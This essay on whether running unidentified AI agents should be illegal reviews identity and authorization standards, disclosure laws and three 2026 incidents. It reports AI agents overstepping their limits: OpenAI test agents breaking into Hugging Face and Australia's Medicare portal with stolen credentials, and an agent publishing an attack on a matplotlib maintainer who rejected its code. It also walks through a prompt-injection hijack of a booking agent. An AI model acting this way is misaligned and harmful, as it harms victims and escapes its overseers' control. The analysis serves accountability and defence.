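# Should it be illegal to run AI agents without identification and a record of their authority, and above what threshold?

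## What a ban on unidentified agents would forbid

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, accounts or other software so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can book a flight, pay an invoice, write to a supplier or change files on someone else's server. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), agents differ from chatbots because they deal directly with the outside world rather than only with a user, and from traditional software because they can work from vague instructions rather than needing exact ones.

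An AI agent can run without showing who runs it or what that person has allowed it to do. Proposals to change this range from voluntary labels to criminal penalties, and they often use "identification" to mean several different things. Whether it should be illegal to run an unidentified agent therefore depends on what the agent would have to show and what legal consequences the person running it would face.

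Existing law is little help in defining an agent. The EU's AI Act, the main European statute on AI, regulates AI systems of every design and does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes them by five features: they break a goal into steps, use outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time, change things in the outside world, and adjust the plan to the results. According to a commentary from Conventus Law, the European Commission considered adding agentic concepts to the Act through a package of amendments but decided against it. A statute on unidentified agents would therefore have to specify which systems count as agents. Autonomy in particular comes in degrees, and the five-feature description fits both an agent that asks before every payment and one that never asks.

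### The people around an agent

When a bakery owner tells an agent to keep her shop stocked with flour, she is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The software company that runs the agent for her is the operator. The mill whose web shop takes the order is the counterparty, a term that also covers banks, private individuals and other agents. The developer is whoever built the agent or the model inside it. One party can hold more than one of these roles. If the baker downloads an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can copy and run) and sets up the agent on her own laptop, she is both principal and operator, and there is no company between her and the mill.

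The AI Act divides the roles differently, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The baker is a deployer because she runs a business, but a rule written for deployers would not cover any private user, such as her customer whose agent orders bread for Sunday breakfast.

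*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) attaches the ID to the instance, roughly one user's running session, as a tail number belongs to a single Boeing 747 rather than to the model. This matters because two bakeries may use the same agent product with different instructions and bank accounts, and an attacker may hijack one agent while the other works normally.

### Four duties under one word

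The lightest duty is disclosure, which means telling the counterparty that it is dealing with an AI. An email to the mill's sales clerk might open with a line saying that an automated assistant wrote it, which helps her judge the message. But Chan and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that someone who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. The clerk may also have nobody to pursue if the order goes wrong.

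An agent ID fills that gap by letting someone trace an action to a particular agent and to a responsible person or organisation. That party's name need not be public. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone has a good reason to ask, much as internet providers share subscriber information with criminal investigators. They take this option seriously because open identification can expose people to harassment and hinder whistleblowing. A ban on unidentified agents could therefore let the baker stay anonymous to the mill, provided that someone could trace the agent to her.

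An authority record is a checkable statement of what the principal has allowed the agent to do. A baker's agent, for example, might be allowed to buy only flour, for no more than €500 a month, until the end of December. An agent with a genuine ID can still order forty tonnes that the baker never wanted, and the mill has no reliable way to notice unless it can see the limit.

The last of the four is the log, a record of what the agent did, including the tools it called, the inputs it sent and the results that came back. The counterparty normally receives no part of it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that the record has to come largely from the deployer, who runs the agent and generally has access to everything it outputs, while the provider of a single service sees only the part that concerns that service. A full log is also the most intrusive of the four,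 since the log of an agent that reads the baker's email would contain copies of some of that email.

An operator can meet any one of these duties and fail the others. For example, an agent may tell everyone that it is an AI even though nobody can trace it to a person or organization.

### What identification is for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out the purposes most clearly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it after a meeting that Singapore organised that May, with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. It has no legal force. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, including traceable identity, which starts from the need to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation".

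Traceable identity requires an agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials, which are digitally signed statements that a counterparty can check. The credentials should list what the agent may do and expire after a time, and the agent should be unable to transfer them. This combines an agent ID with an authority record. Logging falls under a separate principle, auditability. Bengio and colleagues say traceable identity lets counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, lets investigators attribute actions afterwards, and lets someone intervene when a system malfunctions or causes harm.

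The mill verifies the agent before shipping anything, so it can rely only on what the agent shows at that moment, which means its ID and, for any significant order, its authority record. Disclosure does little more than make the clerk cautious, and a log on the operator's server does not help her. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent research has converged on delegated authority as the central element. They cite the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, which argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user and should prove both who they are and what they may do.

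Attribution needs both the ID and the log. The ID leads to the operator, and the log helps to establish whether the agent misread its instruction, was hijacked, or did what its user asked. Attribution is harder when agents create other agents. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a scenario in which a swindler's agent sets up several sub-agents, possibly with different companies, and has each one place scam calls. If every sub-agent's ID points back to its parent, the police can follow the chain to the swindler. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest gain, because the police might find the swindler anyway by tracing internet addresses, with more time and effort, and the swindler could choose a company that issues no IDs.

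Stopping a malfunctioning agent depends on reaching someone who can shut it down. If an agent floods discussion forums with spam, each forum can cancel its access key, but the agent can still move to the next forum. If the agent has a common ID across forums, their complaints reach the same operator, who can shut it down if there is a working off switch. An authority record also helps if the principal can revoke it, because every counterparty that checks the record will then refuse the agent.

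### From a voluntary standard to a crime

A legislature can put different amounts of force behind any of the four duties. The main instruments, from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Instrument | Who bears the duty | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Developers and operators who choose to adopt it | No legal penalty, perhaps a loss of trust or custom |
| Condition of access to a service | The operator; also the counterparty, if a statute compels it to ask | The service refuses, slows or limits the agent; a counterparty that fails to ask may face a fine |
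| Presumption of liability | The operator, or whomever the statute names | After a loss, that person must disprove responsibility or pay |
| Registration duty | The operator or the developer, before the agent starts work | A fine, or an order to stop |
| Criminal prohibition | The person who runs the agent | Prosecution, even if nobody suffered a loss |

Voluntary standards can succeed. Chan and colleagues note that encrypted web connections became the norm because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for them, without central enforcement. But a certificate issued without checks is most useful to operators with something to hide. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without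 it.

*IDs for AI Systems* leans towards setting conditions on agents' access to services. It advises against universal ID requirements, because IDs bring their own burdens and privacy risks, and recommends limited experiments where agents can do the most damage, such as large financial transactions and contact with people. A payment service could slow down agents that carry no ID but still let them in. A government could go further and require banks to ask for one. One advantage is that a bank is easy to find and to fine, while the operator of a stray agent may not be. But the bank must first tell agents from people. An undeclared agent, one that presents no ID and may look like a human user, could pass through the ordinary login page, and tests that separate humans from machines work only as long as the two behave differently.

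Under a presumption of liability, a baker may still run her agent without an ID, but if a mill that deals with it suffers a loss, the court starts by assuming she is responsible. This deters a known company with assets. It does little when the injured party cannot find out whom to sue, which is the problem IDs are meant to solve.

If the law required registration, it would be hard to decide what to register. Bengio and colleagues report that some systems create, copy and delete short-lived agents so quickly that giving each one lasting credentials becomes infeasible. A register of individual agents would be out of date within minutes. A register of operators or agent products would stay accurate longer, but it would not identify which instance placed a given order.

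The simplest criminal ban would make it an offence to run an agent that acts on other people's systems without an ID that leads to a responsible person. A stricter version would also require a record of the agent's authority, so running even a traceable agent would be illegal without proof of its permission. Drafters would also have to decide what state of mind the offence requires, if any. If it requires none, it would cover a baker who forgot to renew her agent's ID. Requiring intent to deceive would exclude her, but prosecutors would then have to prove the intent of someone who may have taken care not to be found.

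### What bot-disclosure laws already require

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in effect since July 2019, bans only some uses of undeclared bots. It makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to promote a sale or sway a vote. Anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot avoids liability under the section and doesn't have to give a name. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so it may not cover an agent working through an account that its owner also uses. It imposes no duty on platforms. According to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, private individuals can't sue under the law, though they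 may try claims under unfair competition law.

A later bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), would have required users of bots to ensure that the bots disclosed that they were bots at first contact and answered truthfully if asked, with a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. It stalled in committee in August 2025. Even this bill would have required disclosure only of whether the other party was a bot or a human. California requires more of businesses that use automatic dialling devices. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a live caller must first give the name, address and telephone number of the organisation behind the call.

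Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and confirms that the duty does not cover communication purely between machines. The baker's agent must therefore disclose that it is an AI when it emails the mill's clerk, but not when it orders through an automated interface that no person reads.

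The wording of Article 50(1) thus requires only disclosure that an agent is an AI, as California's law does. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 say that an agent should also disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. This is a real but limited step towards traceability. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They call for the agent to name that person to the people it deals with, not to other machines, and for verifiable disclosure of its AI identity only as far as feasible. They mention that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and authorisations, but do not require this. Article 50(1) does not require a log either, and the Act's record-keeping rule covers only systems that it classes as high-risk.

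### Questions for every case

Rules this different become comparable once one asks the same things of each.

- Whom does the rule cover? California's law binds the person who uses the bot, Article 50(1) the provider who built the system. A private individual running a home-made agent is the hard case for both the drafter and the enforcer.
- What must the agent show? It could be the bare fact of being an AI, a traceable ID, or proof of authority. A log may have to exist without the agent showing it to anyone.
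- To whom? The audience may be a human reader, every website the agent visits, or only an authority with a warrant.
- Who checks? A name that the agent merely types into an email satisfies a rule only on paper.
- What happens to an agent that shows nothing? Under California's law nothing happens unless someone can prove an intent to deceive. Under Article 50(1) the provider risks a fine, and the agent may go on working in the meantime. To keep such an agent out, a bank, a website or a hosting company would need both the duty to turn it away and some means of recognising it.

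## The technical standards that a law could require

A law that banned running AI agents without standard protocols would have to name the protocols, and as of December 2026 no single one would be enough. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) compared ten standards, drafts and guidelines and found that none covers the full life of an agent's identity. They consider authentication, checking who is making a request, the most mature part. Delegation works in simple cases, where one person gives one agent access to one service, but not when agents pass authority on to other agents. A legislature could therefore cite established standards for identifying agents, at least those that companies run, but would struggle to find equivalent standards for recording their authority.

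### Buying one flight for up to €400

Suppose the baker wants to visit a trade fair in Milan and allows her agent to buy one flight for up to €400. The steps below combine established standards with current proposals.

She first logs in to an authorisation server, a computer that the airline trusts to issue permissions. It could belong to the airline or to an outside identity provider. The standard for this step is OpenID Connect, which lets one service confirm to another who has logged in. People use it when they sign in to a new website with an account they already have elsewhere. The agent never needs her password.

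The server then issues the agent a credential using OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account without handing over the password. Someone might use OAuth to let a calendar app read their appointments but not their email. This credential, called a token, is a short signed file that identifies the baker and the agent, lists what the agent may buy and expires after an hour. Plain OAuth permissions tend to be too coarse for this, and are often little more than "read" or "write". According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows finer limits. The server could use it to limit the agent to one ticket to Milan on 12 March, in the baker's name, for no more than €400.

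The token should identify the baker and the agent separately. If the agent reuses the baker's token, the airline's records will show that she bought the ticket herself. Otsuka and colleagues describe an on-behalf-of flow, in which the agent presents its own credential together with the baker's token and receives a new token that identifies each of them in a separate field. The airline can then tell that an agent bought the ticket and on whose behalf.

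The server must also be sure that it is dealing with the right agent and not another program on the same machine. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program an identity that other programs can check. Before issuing one, SPIFFE's companion software inspects the program, including the account it runs under and a fingerprint of the package it came from. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, already uses SPIFFE and OAuth together in production. SPIFFE suits companies that control their own machines. If the baker set up the agent on her laptop, she could in principle run the same software, but the airline would have no reason to trust identities she issued herself.

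The agent finds a fare of €372 and sends an order signed with its private key, a secret number that only this agent should hold. The signature covers the details of that one request, including the time, so nobody can copy it and use it for another order. The airline also checks that the key is the one the server tied the token to. An ordinary "bearer" token isn't tied to a key, so anyone who gets hold of it can use it, like a cinema ticket.

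*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a sequence of checks that the airline could run before accepting the order. The airline verifies the agent's signed identity document, looks at how strongly the issuer vouches for it, applies its own policy, compares the order with limits such as a spending cap, and confirms that nobody has revoked the identity. If any check fails, the airline refuses the order.

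The airline can easily compare €372 with €400, but it is harder to check that the baker has not changed her mind. If the airline verifies the token without contacting the server, it cannot know that she cancelled the trip five minutes ago. If it contacts the server for every order, a fault at the server stops sales, and the server's owner learns where she shops. As a compromise, the token can expire quickly, so that it stays usable for at most an hour after she cancels. The limit of one flight is also hard to enforce, because two airlines could each receive the same token, find it valid and sell her a ticket. To prevent this, the server has to restrict the token to one airline, or somebody has to keep a shared record of whether the agent has already used it.

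After the sale, both sides log it. In Sharif's design, a log entry contains hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the request and the response. Logging this way exposes less private information, because the log need not contain the baker's emails. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks every later link. But Sharif acknowledges that the chain alone cannot show that the early entries were genuine, and recommends regularly depositing a fingerprint with an outside witness. The chain also cannot show that the principal authorised or wanted the purchase.

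The agent may also hand part of the job, such as searching for fares, to a sub-agent. The sub-agent should receive permission to search but not to pay, since authority should only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace it back to the person at the start. No widely used token format carries the whole chain in a verifiable form. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one server uses "travel booking" and another uses "purchase, flights, maximum €400", the airline's software may be unable to tell which permission is narrower. NIST mentions the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to help with such chains, but describes it as work in progress.

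### Credentials for parties that do not know each other

The airline in this example already trusts the authorisation server, but a guesthouse in Milan probably does not. Verifiable credentials are meant for this situation. They are signed statements in a format from the World Wide Web Consortium. The holder keeps them in a digital wallet and shows them to a recipient, who can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. The baker's agent could carry one that allows it to book a single room for two nights. The guesthouse would still have to recognise the issuer.

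If a law named either approach, it would also favour some suppliers over others. SpruceID, a company that sells digital credentials, argued in its comments to NIST that authorisation policies should be signed, portable documents that different systems can verify. It considers this much better than setting permissions separately for each resource. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which is responsible for OpenID Connect, described the identity infrastructure on which agents rely as "still maturing in its use and deployment" in its own comments.

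### Who is writing the missing standards

In the United States the work falls mainly to NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and advancing research on the security and identity of agents. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will produce "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards. Operators can legally ignore such guidelines unless a legislature or regulator makes them compulsory.

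A separate NIST project deals with identity in more detail. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments between February and April on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The concept paper consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. Its scope is also too narrow for a ban. Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside organisations, such as office assistants and security tools, because an organisation has more control over its own agents and the systems they access. They leave external agents from untrusted sources, which a ban would mainly target, to possible later work.

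The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since warned, in its August post, against lending passwords to agents and giving them long-lived keys. In September it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). In October it released *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten design principles for corporate and consumer agents. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a log that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

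There is still no finished guide to implementing them. In mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and had yet to draft a project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government itself had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

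The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft, and submission does not imply approval. Sharif's framework is one such individual draft. It does not define a message format that software could implement, and it expires on 27 February 2027. It carries the standard notice that such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". A competing draft called AIMS treats agents as running programs and builds directly on SPIFFE and OAuth, whereas Sharif adds a separate "agent passport" and a five-level scale of trust. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed AIMS in April, its section on security considerations still read "TODO Security". Neither draft was an adopted standard, so a statute that named one could end up referring to a text that its authors had replaced or abandoned.

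The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on 9 July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The group cannot issue binding standards, but it passes its reports and specifications to bodies that can, including the ITU study group responsible for X.509, the certificate standard behind secure web connections. It scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris and further meetings for January and May 2027, so a finished international standard seems unlikely before the second half of 2027.

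Agents already use industry protocols that were not built to establish who is responsible for an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. It supports OAuth, but once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can generally use every tool there, as Otsuka and colleagues explain. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic way to verify identity. Because he is also proposing a remedy, the figure needs independent confirmation. Google's A2A protocol lets an agent publish a card describing what it can do and who runs it, but no third party vouches for its contents. If a law accepted any standard protocol, an operator might comply by publishing a card with a false name.

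A better-drafted law would specify the required result and let a regulator approve protocols as they mature. It could require, for example, that a counterparty be able to verify who is responsible for an agent, what limits apply and whether the principal has withdrawn permission. Legislators would still have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalties are. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that a standard can define how to authenticate an agent but cannot settle those questions.

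### How far existing infrastructure goes

At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well a government service can use existing infrastructure to answer the questions it must ask before letting an agent act. Biometric Update reports four ratings, which the table applies to the flight.

| What the service must establish | Rating | In the flight example |
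|---|---|---|
| Who is approving the action, using a national ID system | Strong | The baker is who she claims to be |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial | The agent works for the baker |
| That a person may represent a company | Weak | The baker may spend the bakery's money |
| That a specific action falls within the agent's authority | To be built | The agent may buy this ticket at this price |

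These are one institution's judgements about public services, not measurements, and a large airline may have better systems than some governments. But they match what Otsuka and colleagues found in the protocols, which is that it is much easier to establish who a person is than what their agent may do. A law that required only an agent ID linked to a verified person could build on the national ID systems that many countries already have, but one that also required an authority record would depend on the part that Eichholtzer says nobody has built yet.

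She specified that such a record should identify the principal, the person granting the authority and the agent receiving it. It should also state the permitted acts and their limits, whether several people must act jointly, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the agent may pass its authority on. A legislature could adopt this list as its definition of the record without choosing a protocol.

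A service could then check the record by holding it itself, querying an official source or accepting a signed document such as a verifiable credential. Finland already has such an official source, Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, which lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organisation. Extending it to agents would require adding their names to a database and also dealing with limits like the baker's €400.

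### What a valid credential cannot show

Even if every airline carried out all of these checks, some problems would remain. One is that several agents may share an API key, which is in effect a password for software. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own. If a travel company runs fifty agents on one key, the airline sees a single customer and cannot tell from the key which agent bought the wrong ticket.

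Separate keys help, but anyone who copies an agent together with its key has a second agent whose signatures cannot be distinguished from the original's. A company can make this harder by keeping the key in a chip that never releases it, so a copy on another machine cannot sign. Sharif recommends such hardware for high-assurance deployments and would allow others to keep the key in the agent's memory. Requiring the hardware for every agent would exclude many home-made ones, but without that requirement some IDs would belong to more than one agent.

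SPIFFE works better than a registry for agents that exist for only one tool call, because it issues identities automatically and can give each of thousands of copies of an agent its own identity. A law could reasonably require the operator to keep a record of these identities.

Forking, when an agent splits into two copies halfway through a task, is harder to handle. If both copies keep the token and the key, each can buy a ticket. The server could issue each copy a new, narrower token, but only if the software running the agent reports the split. An operator who wanted to get around a spending limit would have little reason to report it.

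The standards handle theft best. Tying a token to a key stops a thief who has only the token, but not one who has also copied the key. If the baker instead lends her agent the password to her airline account, the airline sees an ordinary customer logging in, and none of the mechanisms for agents apply. NIST says this has become common. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at credentials that link agents to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. A ban could make this password sharing illegal without making it easier to detect. NIST's answer is to make the secure method the easy one as well.

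As a safeguard, the baker could confirm each purchase on her phone. The OpenID Foundation has a standard for sending such requests to a device the user registered beforehand. Confirming a single flight is a small burden, but confirming hundreds of an agent's purchases every week would be a nuisance, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Otsuka and colleagues also doubt that this approach can keep up with autonomous agents.

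A correctly identified agent can still be hijacked. Suppose that the baker's agent, while comparing fares, opens a travel blog containing a hidden instruction to book a ticket to Lisbon for a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, it still has the right key and a valid token, and the Lisbon flight costs €390. Otsuka and colleagues explain that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, and not the model, its instructions or its intentions. They describe a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. That would not help here, because the hidden instruction changes what the agent does without changing the model.

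Detailed limits would help more. If the token covers only the price and the number of flights, the airline has no reason to refuse the Lisbon booking. If it also specifies the passenger and the destination, the airline can reject the order without knowing that the agent was hijacked. Something outside the agent has to enforce the limits, because the hidden text could make the agent ignore them. This protection is the best technical argument for requiring an authority record as well as an ID. An attacker could still steer the agent towards the worst flight to Milan within the €400 limit.

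If the token was too loose and the Lisbon booking went through, the ID would lead investigators to the baker, who did nothing wrong. Under a presumption of liability, she would have to show that someone had hijacked her agent. Her best evidence would be the text of the blog page, but a log that stored only fingerprints to protect her privacy would not contain it. She would be unable to prove her case unless the operator had kept a copy of what the agent read.

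## Tracing the agents behind three incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI agents caused harm before the people affected knew who was running them. In February an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In June an agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public files. In July a group of agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, owned the June and July agents and was testing them.

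| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11 to 13 July | 19 June | 11 February |
| When the affected party noticed | Within days; it went public on 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email | By the next day |
| When the operator knew | 20 July | 11 August | Unclear |
| When the affected party heard from the operator | 20 July | 10 September | Mid-February, anonymously |
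| Time until it could name the operator | 9 days | 83 days | The operator gave no name |
| What made the link | Both companies held the same stolen credentials | OpenAI searched its old test runs | The operator came forward |

The dates of the Medicare portal access and of OpenAI's email are in Australian time and come from documents tabled in parliament, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The two events were 83 days apart by either country's calendar. News reports often combine the American date of the access, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email, which makes the gap 84 days.

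### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

The attack on Hugging Face shows that even a very detailed log kept by the victim is no substitute for an agent ID. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI agents to reconstruct the attack within hours. It still could not tell which model the attackers had used, or whether a company hosted that model or the attackers ran an open-weight one themselves. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without naming a suspect.

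OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible either. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

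The server name served as an accidental ID, but on its own it could not show whether OpenAI's staff, its agents or an intruder had been using the server. Other clues led to people who had done nothing wrong. The agents had logged in with the credentials of real Hugging Face users, and one agent had worked through a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its account of third parties' involvement on 30 July. The maintainers of the test that OpenAI's agents were taking had played no part in OpenAI's run.

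An ID requirement would have shortened the nine days only if the agents had shown their IDs to Hugging Face. An agent that has exceeded its limits can withhold its own credential, and these agents had other people's credentials to use instead.

Separate IDs for research agents might have helped OpenAI's own investigators. Many of the agents shared one credential for the server that supplied their software packages, until OpenAI withdrew it from new work in early July. But OpenAI's staff also failed to recognise how serious the agents' activity was, even when they knew whose agents were involved. On 27 June, responders had already linked suspicious network activity to a particular evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

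### Why the Australian government waited 83 days

Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed its breach. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of past activity, which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

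OpenAI detected the access on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). For about 53 of the 83 days, therefore, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for about 30 it knew but had not told the government. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

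The email then went to an address for security tip-offs from the public. It arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The sender had already identified itself, but nobody with authority had seen the message, so an ID would not have prevented this delay.

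An ID presented before the break-in could still have helped trace the agent. The agent first visited the portal for routine access to statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If it had presented an ID with those first requests, the agency's own server log would have linked the visit to OpenAI on 19 June, even if the agent had dropped the ID before breaking in. This is the strongest case for an ID duty among the three incidents, but it assumes that the agency would have recorded the ID and that someone would have noticed the intrusion and checked the log.

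Records of this kind would also reduce a government's dependence on what companies choose to tell it. McMullen's *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* draws this lesson from the Medicare case and argues that governments need to hold their own records. McMullen runs a company that sells security infrastructure for agents and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but it has some merit. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told a parliamentary committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites. An Australian agency would need its own logs to test that claim.

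OpenAI has since become faster at reporting improper access, without being required to identify its agents. Infobae reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this allowed it to notify the government of New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. This is one case, described by the company, but it suggests that live monitoring could remove most of the first delay and that a deadline for notifying victims could remove most of the second.

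The Australian government is moving toward mandatory reporting of AI incidents. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Companies now decide for themselves whether to notify victims. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty, according to a Reuters story in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government has not yet said what the reporting deadline would be.

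### Rules that start too late for agents under test

OpenAI's agents acted during testing, before any customer could use them, and Biometric Update notes that the same was true of similar incidents at Anthropic. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that required IDs only for released agents would not have covered it.

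A law that applied on "deployment" might not work much better. OpenAI could say it had deployed nothing and was only running an evaluation. A prosecutor could answer that letting an agent browse government websites counts as using it, whatever the company calls it. A statute could settle the argument by defining deployment to include internal use.

The law could also avoid the word and require an ID for any agent with access to other people's systems. This would have covered the Medicare agent, whose task was to research medical spending on the internet. It would probably have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and would have seen no reason to give them IDs. To cover them, the law would have to apply to every agent with tools, including those in sealed test environments. That could mean billions of IDs, judging by the number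 of runs in OpenAI's review.

A company's gateway to the internet could attach the ID instead. OpenAI already had a central system through which some research agents fetched web pages. If that system added the company's ID to every request, an agent using it could not leave the ID off. This might have identified the Medicare agent from its first visit, but it would not have identified the agents at Hugging Face, which reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended.

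The alternative is to regulate the testing. The Standard reports that Australia's planned AI regulator would oversee security controls during both development and deployment. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*) that companies should regularly update the government on their evaluations. She wants these evaluations to cover how agents reach their results as well as whether they succeed. This would address the Medicare case quite directly, because the agent had an ordinary research task and the problem was how it carried out that task.

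Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University has proposed a narrower approach, according to Biometric Update. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator and reduce the risks only where a model combines serious cyber capability with foreseeable exposure. This would spare most small developers, but deciding what is foreseeable is hard. OpenAI did not expect its test agents to reach Hugging Face in July, but some of its research agents had gained access to the internet in May, and an internal team had noticed. A regulator could reasonably say the risk was foreseeable from then on.

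### What anyone learned about MJ Rathbun's operator

No AI company ran the February agent. It used an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to propose a small performance improvement to matplotlib. Shambaugh rejected the change, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post about him. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his earlier contributions, used them to portray him as a hypocrite and accused him of selfishness.

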